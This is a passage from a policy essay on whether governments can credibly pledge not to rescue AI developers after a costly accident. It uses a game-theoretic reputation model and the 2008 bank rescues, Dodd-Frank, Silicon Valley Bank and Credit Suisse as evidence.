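Game theorists explain this with the example of a chain store that has branches in twenty towns and may face a new competitor in each. A price war in one town costs the store more than sharing the market would, but it might scare off competitors in the other nineteen. In 1978, however, the economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that the store will not fight in the last town, because there are no competitors left to scare off. Everyone can foresee that, so fighting in the nineteenth town scares nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

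Economists found a way around this in the early 1980s. If competitors think the store might be the kind that always fights, even an ordinary store has a reason to fight early on, to keep them unsure. A government can benefit from the same doubt, since the owners in the earlier two-stage example complied once they thought the chance of a refusal was about 58 percent.

The value of the reputation depends on how many developers are watching and how long they remember the refusal. In that example, the government needed at least $400 billion of future deterrence to justify refusing. Sacks counts five developers, so suppose the other four are watching and the refusal makes each of them follow rules it would otherwise break. As before, each year of compliance by one developer is worth $8 billion after costs.

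Let r be the rate at which the government discounts future benefits, and h the chance each year that the reputation disappears, perhaps because a softer government takes office. The value of the refusal, in billions of dollars, is then roughly:

R = (4 × 8) / (r + h)

If r is 3 percent, R reaches $400 billion only when h is 5 percent or lower, so the reputation has to last at least twenty years on average. If it lasts eight years, or two presidential terms, R is only about $206 billion. The table adds R to the $100 billion that a refusal saves, and the sum is the most damage a government could accept and still gain by refusing.

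| Average life of the reputation | Most damage worth accepting, with four other developers | Most damage worth accepting, with one other developer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $214 billion | $129 billion |
| 8 years | $306 billion | $152 billion |
| 20 years | $500 billion | $200 billion |
| 40 years | $682 billion | $245 billion |

When there are more developers, more of them can learn from a refusal, and one of them is more likely to be able to take over the failed company's customers. Both effects weaken as the industry shrinks to one or two companies.

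AI is still a difficult case for the reputation argument. The chain store can risk its first fight because it stands to lose profits in only one town out of twenty. A government might face only one or two AI disasters in a generation, and the first could be the largest.

A state could try to build a reputation for refusing rescues in smaller cases, but these would prove little. Even a government that would certainly rescue a dominant developer might let a small start-up go bankrupt, because the failure would do it little harm. Withdrawing a dominant developer's cover before any accident would be better evidence, since it would show that officials were willing to enforce the conditions against an important company. Developers would still not know whether the same officials would refuse a rescue once the company was collapsing.

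### What a pledge adds

A promise is weak if the politicians making it may not be in charge. The Federal Reserve can make emergency loans with the Treasury Secretary's approval, and the Treasury has a separate fund that it can use with the president's consent. Manríquez points out that neither needs a new vote in Congress, although the law bars the Federal Reserve from using such loans to rescue a single failing company. Democrats in Congress could block a rescue that required new money, but the administration would decide on many other kinds. Its 2025 statement came from anonymous officials describing their plans at the time, and would not bind a later president.

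A pledge can still make a rescue politically harder for the people who gave it. Waters is in line to chair the House committee that oversees the banks, and if she supported a rescue she would have to explain publicly why she had changed her mind. The 2025 episode may have had a similar effect on the Trump administration. Leicht thinks a bailout became much harder once the White House had committed itself against one and critics were alert to the possibility.

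The pledges would be worth more if both parties made them, because a change of government would then be less likely to end the policy. The table shows that, with four other developers, the government can accept almost $200 billion more in damage if its reputation lasts twenty years instead of eight. The idea has attracted some Republican interest. Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urges the party to embrace it on free-market grounds. But all thirteen original sponsors of the House resolution are Democrats.

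The strictest pledges are probably the hardest to believe. The House resolution opposes special assistance meant to sustain an insolvent AI company's operations. That seems to rule out a short-term loan to keep a developer's models running in hospitals, even after a bankruptcy court has wiped out the shareholders. It would also be hard to reconcile with the proposal on Schneier on Security to turn failed developers into national laboratories under democratic control.

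A developer could expect a government to abandon a promise of no public support within days of a serious failure. A promise that owners would get nothing while essential services continued would be easier to keep. Bankruptcy can already work this way. A company can keep operating while a court reorganises its debts, but only if someone pays for the electricity and staff in the meantime.

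## The rescues of 2008, set against what officials had said

The politicians who pledged in 2026 to refuse an AI bailout have not yet had to keep their word. American officials had to decide whether to keep theirs several times in 2008 and 2009. They had disclaimed or ruled out support for some of the companies that ran into trouble. They often provided it anyway, once within three days, but they held to a few of their refusals.

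### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Bear Stearns

The plainest disclaimer appeared on the securities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that Congress had chartered to support home lending. It stated that the United States did not guarantee the securities, but few investors took it seriously. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, quotes government auditors who wrote in 2004 that Wall Street generally assumed the government would help in an emergency. Investors had some reason to expect this, because each company could borrow up to $2.25 billion from the Treasury under certain conditions, and the government had helped Fannie Mae through heavy losses in the early 1980s.

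Economists call this an implicit guarantee, meaning that investors expect a rescue although no law promises one. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac benefited from it long before the government rescued them. They borrowed more cheaply than companies with the highest credit rating, and they could carry at least twice as much debt relative to their capital as commercial banks did. Between 1995 and 2003, the share of American home mortgages that they held or guaranteed grew from a third to almost half.

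In July 2008 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, asked Congress for the power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, arguing that he would be less likely to need the power if he had it. On September 6 their regulator took control of them to prevent a default on $5.4 trillion of obligations. Paulson used his new power the next day, when the Treasury agreed to put up to $100 billion into each company. The Treasury removed that limit in December 2009.

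Nobody had issued a comparable disclaimer about Bear Stearns, but as an investment bank it had no ordinary right to borrow from the Federal Reserve. In March 2008 its clients and trading partners withdrew so much money that it used up nearly all its cash in four days. The Fed lent $29 billion against a portfolio of Bear's mortgage assets so that JPMorgan Chase would buy the company. Shareholders received $10 a share, about a third of the last closing price, and lenders lost nothing. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the market normally decides which companies survive, but the damage from this failure would have been extremely difficult to contain.

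Thomas Baxter, the general counsel of the New York Fed, later said that executives at Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank than Bear Stearns, kept expecting taxpayers to bail them out. He said he did not think this was crazy, because they had watched it happen with Bear.

### Lehman Brothers

On Friday, September 12, Paulson gathered the heads of the big Wall Street firms and told them, "There will be no bailout for Lehman", according to CNNMoney (2008). Baxter remembered the message as "not a penny".

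Officials were less firm in private. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* chapter on Lehman describes a New York Fed plan, written two days earlier, which advised officials to decide the most they would finance but hide from the bankers that they were willing to finance anything. Lehman's lawyer, Rodgin Cohen, thought the government was playing a game of chicken to make other banks pay. By Saturday night the tactic seemed to have worked, with the British bank Barclays set to buy Lehman and a group of Wall Street firms set to finance its worst assets.

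The deal collapsed on Sunday. Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's debts, British regulators would not waive the vote, and Paulson would not let the Fed give the guarantee instead. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15.

Lehman is therefore weaker evidence of official resolve than it first appears. The government refused to pay, but until the day before the filing it expected somebody else to do so. Paulson's public refusal seems to have made it harder for him to change course at that point. His chief of staff wrote on Sunday that there was "no way in hell Paulson could blink now". This gives some support to the idea that a pledge makes a rescue politically harder, although the evidence comes from one company over one weekend.

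Officials have given two reasons for refusing to rescue Lehman. On September 23 Bernanke testified that the Fed and the Treasury had declined to commit public money, and that investors had had time to prepare for the firm's failure. Two weeks later he began saying that the Fed had lacked the legal power to help, and Paulson has defended the decision the same way. The law allowed an emergency loan only if it was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional reserve bank that made it. Bernanke said Lehman did not have enough collateral, the assets a lender can keep if the borrower fails to repay. He told the Commission in 2010 that he regretted not being more straightforward in his first testimony.

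In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Laurence Ball (2016) rejects the legal explanation. He finds no sign that officials checked before Lehman failed whether its collateral was adequate, so he calculates this himself. On reasonable valuations, Lehman had about $570 billion in assets and about as much in liabilities, but $115 billion of those liabilities were unsecured debts not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded payment at once, Lehman would have had to borrow $455 billion, and it could have offered the Fed $570 billion of collateral.

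Ball thinks Lehman needed much less, about $88 billion to keep operating for some weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending program would accept as collateral. The Fed limited Lehman's access to that program. A week later, it gave the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch the access it had denied to Lehman's London arm.

Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Fed could lawfully lend to an insolvent company, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. Bernanke argued that Lehman's creditors would have taken the Fed's money and left, and that taxpayers would have lost tens of billions of dollars. In Ball's extreme case, the Fed would have lost money only if Lehman's assets had fallen by another fifth in value, a margin that is comfortable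 in normal times but was less so in the autumn of 2008.

Still, the evidence for a deliberate choice is stronger. When the Commission asked Bernanke how large the collateral shortfall was, he did not give a figure. The Commission concluded that officials had refused for several reasons, including the lack of a buyer, fear of moral hazard and of the political reaction, and a mistaken belief that markets could cope. It also concluded that they cited the law only afterwards. Its chairman, Phil Angelides, called the refusal "a conscious policy decision", according to HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair*. Ball finds that Paulson made the decision, although the law gave that power to the Fed, and that Paulson had said he could not be "Mr. Bailout".

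If Ball is right, the legal limit did little to restrain officials in 2008. They decided for themselves what counted as satisfactory security, and two days after refusing Lehman they accepted shares of highly uncertain value in private insurance companies. Congress has since narrowed this power.

### Why AIG got a loan the next day

On September 16 the Fed's interest-rate committee met, and some members argued that letting Lehman fail was the only way the government could make people believe that no company was too big to fail. That evening the Fed announced a loan of up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG).

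AIG was the world's largest insurance organisation, with more than $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers. The Fed did not regulate it, and it was outside the safety net that protects banks. Its insurance subsidiaries held much of its cash, and their regulators restricted transfers to the parent company, so AIG could run out of money despite its size.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* attributes this to two businesses peripheral to AIG's insurance operations. One sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a security, such as a bundle of mortgages, defaults. AIG had also agreed to provide cash as collateral if the bundles lost value or its own credit rating fell. By September, the demands on it had passed $30 billion.

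The other business lent out securities that belonged to AIG's life insurers, took cash deposits from the borrowers, and invested $45 billion of the cash in mortgage securities. When the borrowers wanted their deposits back, AIG could not sell the mortgage securities to repay them. In early September the borrowers asked for $24 billion.

Officials at first discouraged AIG too. On Saturday, September 13, the Fed told AIG executives not to be particularly optimistic about a loan, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* chapter on AIG. AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, said the "highest levels" had assured him that no government help was coming. That ended his talks with private investors, because every possible deal depended on it.

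The New York Fed's staff understood the case against a loan to AIG. One of them described AIG's threat to dump its assets on the market as "a clear attempt to scare policymakers". Another listed the drawbacks of lending, including more moral hazard and the risk that the Fed would look incoherent if it helped AIG after refusing Lehman. Officials had the same doubts about MJK Clearing in 2001 and were right to hold out against a rescue, but in AIG's case they held out for three days before agreeing to lend.

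Lehman's bankruptcy changed officials' minds. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were trying to assemble a private loan for AIG on Monday, but the prospective lenders decided to protect themselves instead. Meanwhile, a large money market fund, a type of fund savers treat almost as cash, had lost money on nearly $800 million of Lehman's short-term debt, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds. AIG had issued $20 billion of the same kind of debt, four times as much as Lehman. It had also sold banks protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of assets, and nobody knew which banks would be hurt most. Bernanke later said the Fed rescued AIG "very unhappily", because he thought its failure on top of Lehman's would be a complete disaster.

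In terms of the earlier two-stage model, refusing to rescue Lehman increased D, the damage that refusing to rescue AIG would do. Refusing one company to deter the others works only if they have time to become safer before they need help themselves, and AIG had one day.

### What AIG's owners and creditors lost

The terms of the loan were harsh and came close to a punitive rescue. The Federal Reserve (2008) charged interest at 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another, and took all of AIG's assets as collateral. The government received 79.9 percent of the company and a veto over dividends, and it replaced Willumstad. Losing four-fifths of the company would probably have been enough to make the owners in the earlier example comply, since they did so if a rescue cost them at least two-thirds as much as a refusal.

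The government soon relaxed some of these terms. In November the Federal Reserve (2008) cut the interest margin to 3 percentage points, and the Treasury bought $40 billion of new shares. By April 2009 the Treasury had committed nearly $30 billion more and agreed that AIG could skip dividends on the Treasury's shares without owing them later. Total support reached $182 billion, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010).

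A second time-inconsistency problem arises once the state owns most of a company, because high interest charges then mainly weaken the state's own investment, giving it a reason to lower them. The state's share stake, which was the part of the punishment that fell on the old owners, barely changed. A government that wants a rescue to stay punitive should therefore rely more on taking shares than on charging interest.

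In March 2009 AIG made large retention payments to employees of the unit that had sold the swaps, and the Treasury reduced its commitment by $0.2 billion to account for these payments. A state that took over an AI developer would have a similar problem, because it would need the engineers who understood the models, perhaps including some who had ignored the safety conditions.

AIG's creditors lost nothing. More than twenty large American and European financial companies received about $80 billion, the full amount AIG owed them. Officials told the Panel that they had faced a "binary choice" between letting AIG fail and rescuing all of it. The Panel disagreed, arguing that the government could have acted earlier, or lent only if AIG negotiated discounts with its creditors. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed at the time, replied that paying everyone in full was necessary to stop a panic.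 The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the New York Fed had rejected other plans for buying out the swaps, though those plans could have reduced its lending or made that lending safer.

The Panel thought the rescue of AIG had a "poisonous effect" on the market. AIG's credit rating in 2010 was five levels higher than it would have been without access to government money, and investors had concluded that the state would also back other giant financial companies.

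In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected the AIG rescue to lose $36 billion, but AIG eventually repaid the government, which made a profit of nearly $23 billion, as Stempel (2017) reported for Reuters. The profit probably makes future refusals harder to defend, since officials can point to a rescue that cost nothing in the end. However, the AIG rescue is a poor guide to an AI accident. The government gained because AIG's business and assets regained value, whereas it would recover money paid to accident victims only if the developer later earned enough to repay it.

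Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, was run by AIG's former chief executive, Hank Greenberg. It sued the government in November 2011 (Quimbee, *Starr International Co. v. United States*), arguing that the Fed had no right to demand shares in return for a loan. It sought more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders. In 2015 the trial judge agreed that taking the shares had violated the Federal Reserve Act, as the appeal court recounts in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017). But he awarded no damages, because without the loan the shareholders would have owned part of a bankrupt company.

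The appeal court threw out the finding of illegality on the ground that the shareholders had no standing, since any such claim belonged to AIG itself, as Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017) summarises. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. The government kept its profit, but the courts never settled whether it could take a company's shares in this way. Anyone planning a punitive rescue for AI developers would therefore do better to write the power into law than to rely on AIG as a precedent.

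### Congress, the banks and the carmakers

On September 29 the House of Representatives voted down the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion rescue fund. Stock markets fell sharply, and the House passed a revised version on October 3. Bernanke later said that he would have saved Lehman if TARP had existed. He added that if Lehman had survived, the public would never have seen the damage and would have thought such a large intervention unnecessary. On this account, the refusal to rescue Lehman helped make the later rescues politically possible.

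Officials also reversed themselves on a smaller point. During the summer the New York Fed had rejected Lehman's proposal to become a bank holding company, which would have brought it under the Fed's supervision, and Geithner had called the idea "gimmicky". On September 21 the Fed approved the same change for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Many observers took this as an implicit promise that neither would fail.

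On October 14 Paulson announced that the Treasury would put $125 billion into nine large banks, which he described as healthy. One of them, Citigroup, needed another $20 billion less than six weeks later, along with a government guarantee against most of the losses on about $300 billion of its assets. Bank of America received another $20 billion in January 2009, after discovering heavy losses at Merrill Lynch, which it had agreed to buy during the Lehman weekend.

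Of the 2008 rescues, that of the carmakers gives the strongest reason to doubt that a congressional vote would prevent an AI bailout. In December 2008 a bill to lend money to General Motors and Chrysler failed in the Senate. Eight days later President Bush announced loans to them from TARP, which Congress had created for financial institutions. The Obama administration then imposed tougher terms on General Motors. It forced out the chief executive and financed a bankruptcy in 2009 that kept the factories running and left the old shareholders with nothing.

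### The refusals that held

Washington Mutual, a savings bank with more than $300 billion in assets, failed on September 25, 2008. Regulators sold most of it to JPMorgan, which took on the deposits and the debts to financial trading partners but not the unsecured bonds. Nobody protected the owners of those bonds. Customers could use their branches as before.

The next day investors turned on Wachovia, the fourth-largest American bank. The cost of insuring its debt more than doubled, its share price fell 27 percent, and corporate customers withdrew billions of dollars. Regulators then used an exception in a 1991 banking law for the first time, which let them protect all of the bank's creditors. They offered public support for a sale to Citigroup, but Wells Fargo soon made a better offer that needed none. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the losses at Washington Mutual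 had made regulators more afraid to impose losses at Wachovia. As with Lehman and AIG, the government let one firm's creditors take losses and then judged it too dangerous to do the same at the next firm.

CIT Group, which lent to small and medium-sized businesses, was a cleaner success. It had received $2.3 billion from TARP in December 2008 and asked for more help the following July. The government refused. CIT's bondholders lent it $3 billion to keep it operating, and most of them agreed to a reorganisation before it filed for bankruptcy on November 1, 2009. It left bankruptcy about six weeks later and had kept lending throughout. The government lost its $2.3 billion and the shareholders lost everything, but no panic followed.

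An older refusal is closer to exclusion, because the company had broken the law. Drexel Burnham Lambert, the fifth-largest American securities firm, pleaded guilty to securities crimes in 1989, and many of its trading partners cut back their dealings with it. When it collapsed the next year, officials let it go bankrupt, partly because it was no longer closely tied to other large firms. They managed the closure carefully, but the risky corporate bond market that Drexel had created also collapsed, and four other securities firms needed large amounts of money from their parent companies.

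Drexel suggests that an early penalty makes a later refusal easier. If a government publicly withdrew a developer's backstop cover long before any disaster, hospitals and other customers would have a reason to arrange alternatives. Fewer people would then depend on the developer by the time it failed.

### What separated the rescued from the refused

In deciding whom to rescue, officials mainly asked how many other institutions would fail or stop lending if a firm collapsed, and whether anybody else could take over its business. The answers depended heavily on timing. AIG needed money when the crisis was at its worst, while CIT failed after markets had calmed. Size did not decide who got help, since officials rescued Bear Stearns but not Lehman, which was nearly twice as large. Nor did good behaviour, since they rescued AIG, whose collapse the Oversight Panel blamed on its "insatiable appetite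 for risk".

| Company | What the government did | What shareholders kept | What lenders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Financed a sale | About a third of the last share price | Full payment |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Took control | Very little | Full payment |
| Lehman Brothers | Refused help | Nothing | Part of what they were owed |
| AIG | Lent money and took shares | About a fifth of the company | Full payment |
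| Washington Mutual | Closed it and sold it to a rival | Almost nothing | Full payment for depositors, losses for bondholders |
| Citigroup | Bought shares and guaranteed assets | A much smaller part of the company | Full payment |
| General Motors | Financed a bankruptcy | Nothing | Part of what bondholders were owed |
| CIT | Refused further help | Nothing | Part of what they were owed |

Shareholders lost most of their stake in nearly all of these cases, whether or not the government stepped in. A rescue made far more difference to lenders, so Stern and Feldman were right to worry about creditors. Exclusion is aimed mainly at a developer's owners, and for that purpose the 2008 rescues are more encouraging than their reputation suggests. Governments showed that they could save a company's services and still take most of the company from its shareholders.

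But the prospect of such losses had not made these companies careful. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Lehman had based its executives' pay mostly on short-term profits, so they had collected a good deal of money before the company failed. The founders and early employees of an AI developer could likewise sell shares for years before an accident. A punitive rescue would take only the shares they still held, which might not be many.

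### Bank runs and liability claims

Officials in 2008 had hours or days to decide. Bear Stearns used up its cash in four days. The rating agencies downgraded AIG on a Monday afternoon, and it needed the Fed's money on Tuesday. A partial rescue has to be negotiated, and by then there was little time for that. In effect, the Panel complained that officials had wasted the time they had earlier.

Liability claims move much more slowly. People harmed by an AI system would have to show what happened and who was responsible, and the developer could appeal. Starr's suit was about shares rather than injuries, but it took more than six years from filing to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear it. After the $300 billion accident in the earlier example, a developer might have years before it had to pay most of the damages. In that time a government could compensate victims, look for a buyer and prepare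 a bankruptcy like CIT's, so it would find it harder to say that it had only two options.

A developer could still face something like a run. AIG got into trouble well before its swaps had paid out in full, because its customers could demand cash as soon as the payouts looked more likely. Lenders and suppliers of computing power may have similar rights in their contracts with AI developers. Even if they don't, investors could stop providing new money on the day of the accident. A developer with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's might be short of cash long before the first verdict.

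The analogy also fails because the two rescues would have to save different things. AIG's trading partners needed it to pay its debts, so the government could not protect them without covering its liabilities. A hospital that uses an AI model needs the model to work, and has little stake in whether the developer pays damages. A government could therefore keep the model running and leave the damages to the bankruptcy court. But if the model had caused the accident, it might have to be switched off, and even a loan as large as AIG's would not restore the hospital's access to it.

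## Laws passed after 2008 to rule out rescues, and how they fared in 2023

After 2008, Congress took away some of the powers that officials had used to rescue companies. A law that does this is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes a promise harder to break. It can bind officials, who may use only the powers they have, but the legislature that passed it can repeal it, and in an emergency may do so as quickly as the House reversed its vote on TARP in 2008.

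Legislators who fear a crisis tend to write exceptions into a ban on rescues. The strength of the ban then depends on how wide the exceptions are and who decides when they apply.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act took away

The main American law is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Before it, the Federal Reserve could make an emergency loan to a single company, as it did to AIG. The Act limits its emergency lending to programs with "broad-based eligibility" that supply cash to the financial system. The Fed may not lend to insolvent borrowers or set up a program to save one company from bankruptcy, and the Treasury Secretary must approve each program first.

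The Federal Reserve (2015) later wrote these limits into a rule. At least five borrowers must be eligible for a program, and they must pay a penalty rate of interest. Critics of the first draft warned that officials might put two failing companies into one program and call it broad, so the final rule forbids programs designed to save one or more specific companies. The Fed acknowledged that the rule would have prohibited its loans for Bear Stearns and AIG.

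The Fed still has a good deal of discretion in deciding whether circumstances are unusual enough to justify lending and which part of the financial system needs help. Its rule treats a company as insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or has generally failed to pay undisputed debts for 90 days. A company that pays everyone until its money runs out would not count as insolvent under this rule, so the Fed would have to judge its solvency from its accounts. One commenter wanted Congress to approve every program, but the Fed declined and promised to notify Congress within seven days instead.

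These limits are much stricter for one failing company than for an industry in trouble. That makes sense if the aim is to stop favours to particular firms, but it does little to curb the collective risk-taking that Farhi and Tirole described.

Another part of the Act lets the government close a large failing financial company outside ordinary bankruptcy. The U.S. Code's *Orderly liquidation of covered financial companies* requires that shareholders and creditors bear the losses and that the managers responsible leave. The Code's *Ban on certain activities by senior executives and directors* also lets regulators bar executives from the industry for at least two years if those executives profited from serious misconduct that contributed to the failure.

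The Act requires every company that enters its resolution process to be liquidated, and it bans the use of taxpayer money to prevent this. If the company's assets do not cover the cost, the rest of the financial sector must pay. Officials choose whether to start this process, and under the U.S. Code the ban applies only to companies in it, so the ban is less absolute than it sounds.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs a separate process for failed banks with insured deposits. A 1991 law generally requires it to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, even if depositors above the insurance limit lose money. Regulators can set this rule aside under the exception they first used for Wachovia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023), two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board must recommend doing so. The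 Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

Dodd-Frank narrowed this exception. In 2008 regulators used it to help Citigroup while the bank stayed open and its shareholders kept their shares. Since 2010 they have been able to use it only for a bank that the FDIC has already taken over, so they can still use it to protect a bank's customers but not to keep its owners in place.

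### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, and many of its customers were technology start-ups. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit and so uninsured. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

On Thursday, March 9, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Banking Dive calculated that the two sums together equaled 81 percent of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. The bank could borrow through the Fed's ordinary lending only against collateral. According to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), it had just over $5 billion of collateral ready, but more than $150 billion of uninsured deposits.

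Regulators closed the bank on Friday, and at first the FDIC treated it as an ordinary failure. It said that insured customers would have their money by Monday, and that uninsured customers would get part of theirs within a week and a certificate for the rest (FDIC 2023).

On Sunday the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, said on television that the government had bailed out the investors and owners of large banks in the financial crisis, and that "we are not going to do that again" (Lynch, Ayyoub and Shalal, 2023). She added that she was concerned about depositors.

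That evening Yellen, Powell and Gruenberg (2023) announced in *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* that every depositor would have access to all their money on Monday. They had used the exception, and did the same for Signature Bank in New York. Shareholders and some lenders would get no protection, and the senior managers had lost their jobs.

Yellen kept her promise, which covered investors and owners. It is therefore unfair to her to remember this, as many people do, as a government ruling out a bailout in the morning and announcing one in the evening. The rule Congress made in 1991, under which large depositors were supposed to share the losses, did not hold. The Congressional Research Service makes the same distinction, concluding that the government bailed out the banks' uninsured depositors but not their shareholders and leaders.

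The law did little to stop the guarantee for every depositor, because it left the decision to officials who had a weekend to make it. Until then, as Quartz noted, the government had not treated either bank as systemically important. An FDIC advisory panel later questioned whether the guarantee had been necessary (Alexander, 2023, *FDIC scrutinised over move to cover all SVB deposits*). The GAO found that withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the week after the failures, but it could not tell what would have happened without the guarantee. Officials could not tell either when they made the decision, and they had much more to fear from doing too little than too much.

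The Fed also announced a new emergency program on Sunday. According to Mondaq, it was open to any federally insured bank, credit union or savings association that had suitable collateral and could borrow from the Fed in the ordinary way. The Treasury supported it with up to $25 billion. By April 19 it had about $74 billion in loans outstanding, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*. Although two failures had prompted the program, it met the test of broad eligibility because so many institutions could use it.

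### Who paid for the depositors

The FDIC has revised its estimate of the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks several times as it has sold the banks' assets. *Special Assessment Collection* (FDIC, 2025) puts the cost at $16.7 billion as of September 2025, about 7 percent of the $231 billion in uninsured deposits that the banks held in 2022 and a larger share of what was left after the runs. Without that protection, depositors might therefore have recovered most of their money eventually, but a start-up that had to pay its staff that week could not have waited for the FDIC to sell bonds.

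The law requires the FDIC to recover such losses from the industry, so other banks paid. The FDIC charged 114 banking organisations, each with more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits, and spread the payments over eight quarters. It charged smaller banks nothing because it reasoned that large banks had benefited most (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses*, 2023).

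This closely resembles the AI industry pools that collect money after an accident, except that far more companies shared the cost. If one of five frontier developers failed and the other four split $16.7 billion equally, each would owe more than $4 billion. One company's accident could then strain its competitors' finances just when the government needed them to take over its customers.

The bank's former parent company went to court over whether an owner could also be protected as a depositor. It had about $2 billion on deposit at the bank, and regulators blocked access to the money when the bank failed, although they had promised to protect all depositors. A trust that took over the parent's claims sought $1.71 billion.

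In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that Silicon Valley Bank's parent company could recover none of the $1.71 billion it claimed from the FDIC, because the parent was responsible for the executives whose negligence had cost the bank more than that. The FDIC is also suing 17 former executives and directors for billions of dollars (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*).

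Legge reports in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit* that the judge also found that a $294 million dividend the bank had paid its parent in December 2022 was recoverable. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that an AI developer's owners would take money out before an accident. However, the ruling came more than three years after the bank failed, and a higher court could still reverse it.

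### Credit Suisse

A week after the American announcement, Switzerland arranged the rescue of a much larger bank, Credit Suisse. Switzerland had also passed laws after 2008 to prevent such rescues, and it required its most important banks to prepare for their own failure. Credit Suisse had received full marks for its resolution planning only months earlier, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). Resolution means closing or restructuring a failing bank while its essential services continue. The plan relied on a bail-in, which cancels a bank's bonds or turns them into shares so that its lenders pay for its recovery.

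By mid-March 2023 customers were withdrawing so much money that Credit Suisse risked immediate insolvency, according to FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator. On March 19 the government pushed through a takeover by UBS, the country's other big bank, instead of using the plan. It invoked emergency powers and promised billions of francs in public money to cover losses UBS might suffer, as Swissinfo reported.

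The Swiss case is stronger evidence than the American one against the power of law to prevent rescues. American officials used an exception that Congress had written for the purpose, whereas the Swiss authorities had a prepared plan and "chose not to implement" it, according to an expert group's report for the Swiss Federal Department of Finance. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central bankers and regulators, concluded that resolution would have been possible, according to finews.asia's *FSB*. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) says that the board nevertheless defended the Swiss decision and considered the international rules an overall success, though it asked why Switzerland had not used them.

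Switzerland's Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that all the authorities preferred a merger by the time the crisis peaked. They kept restructuring, temporary public ownership and a forced merger in reserve, and the committee could not establish which they would have chosen if the talks with UBS had failed. FINMA's chief executive at the time, Urban Angehrn, defended the planning by saying it had given the authorities options they would not have had ten years earlier. This defence is reasonable, since a government with an alternative can bargain harder, but it also means that the plan served mainly as a fallback.

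UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders about 3 billion francs, while FINMA cancelled about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. Shareholders normally lose their whole investment before bondholders lose anything. A government that wants a rescue to punish the owners should therefore be wary of a negotiated sale, because the owners may get something for agreeing to it.

Switzerland also cannot repeat this solution, because it now has one giant bank and no domestic rival large enough to buy it. FINMA (2025) judged that a bail-in of UBS would be possible, but that UBS's separate emergency plan could not be carried out at the time. If a government let one leading AI developer absorb another after an accident, it would probably find it even harder to refuse to rescue the survivor.

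### What lenders believed

Lenders charge less when they expect a rescue, as they did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so economists have tried to infer lenders' expectations from prices. But it is hard to work out what lenders would have charged if they had not expected a rescue.

In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated that expected state support had been worth up to $70 billion a year to large banks in the United States and up to $300 billion a year to those in the euro area in 2011 and 2012. It used three methods: comparing the bond yields of large and small banks, measuring how much expected support raised large banks' credit ratings, and comparing the price of insurance against a bank's default with the price its shares implied.

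The GAO published a less alarming study the same year, using 42 statistical models to compare American banks' bond yields after adjusting for risk. In all of them, large banks borrowed more cheaply than small ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, large banks paid more from 2011 to 2013. Most of the models also predicted that the advantage would return if credit risk rose to crisis levels, which is when the expectation of a rescue matters most.

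The Financial Stability Board found in its 2021 evaluation that the advantage had shrunk since the crisis but not disappeared. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reached a similar view of the Dodd-Frank Act in its review and warned that every study of the question had possible weaknesses.

The best recent evidence points to a large change. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) used data from 2001 to 2022 to compare what lenders charged the largest American banks before and after the crisis at the same risk of insolvency. They found that borrowing on wholesale markets had become about 170 percent more expensive. The Australian National University, where two of the researchers work, says the likelihood of an insolvent bank getting no bailout more than doubled.

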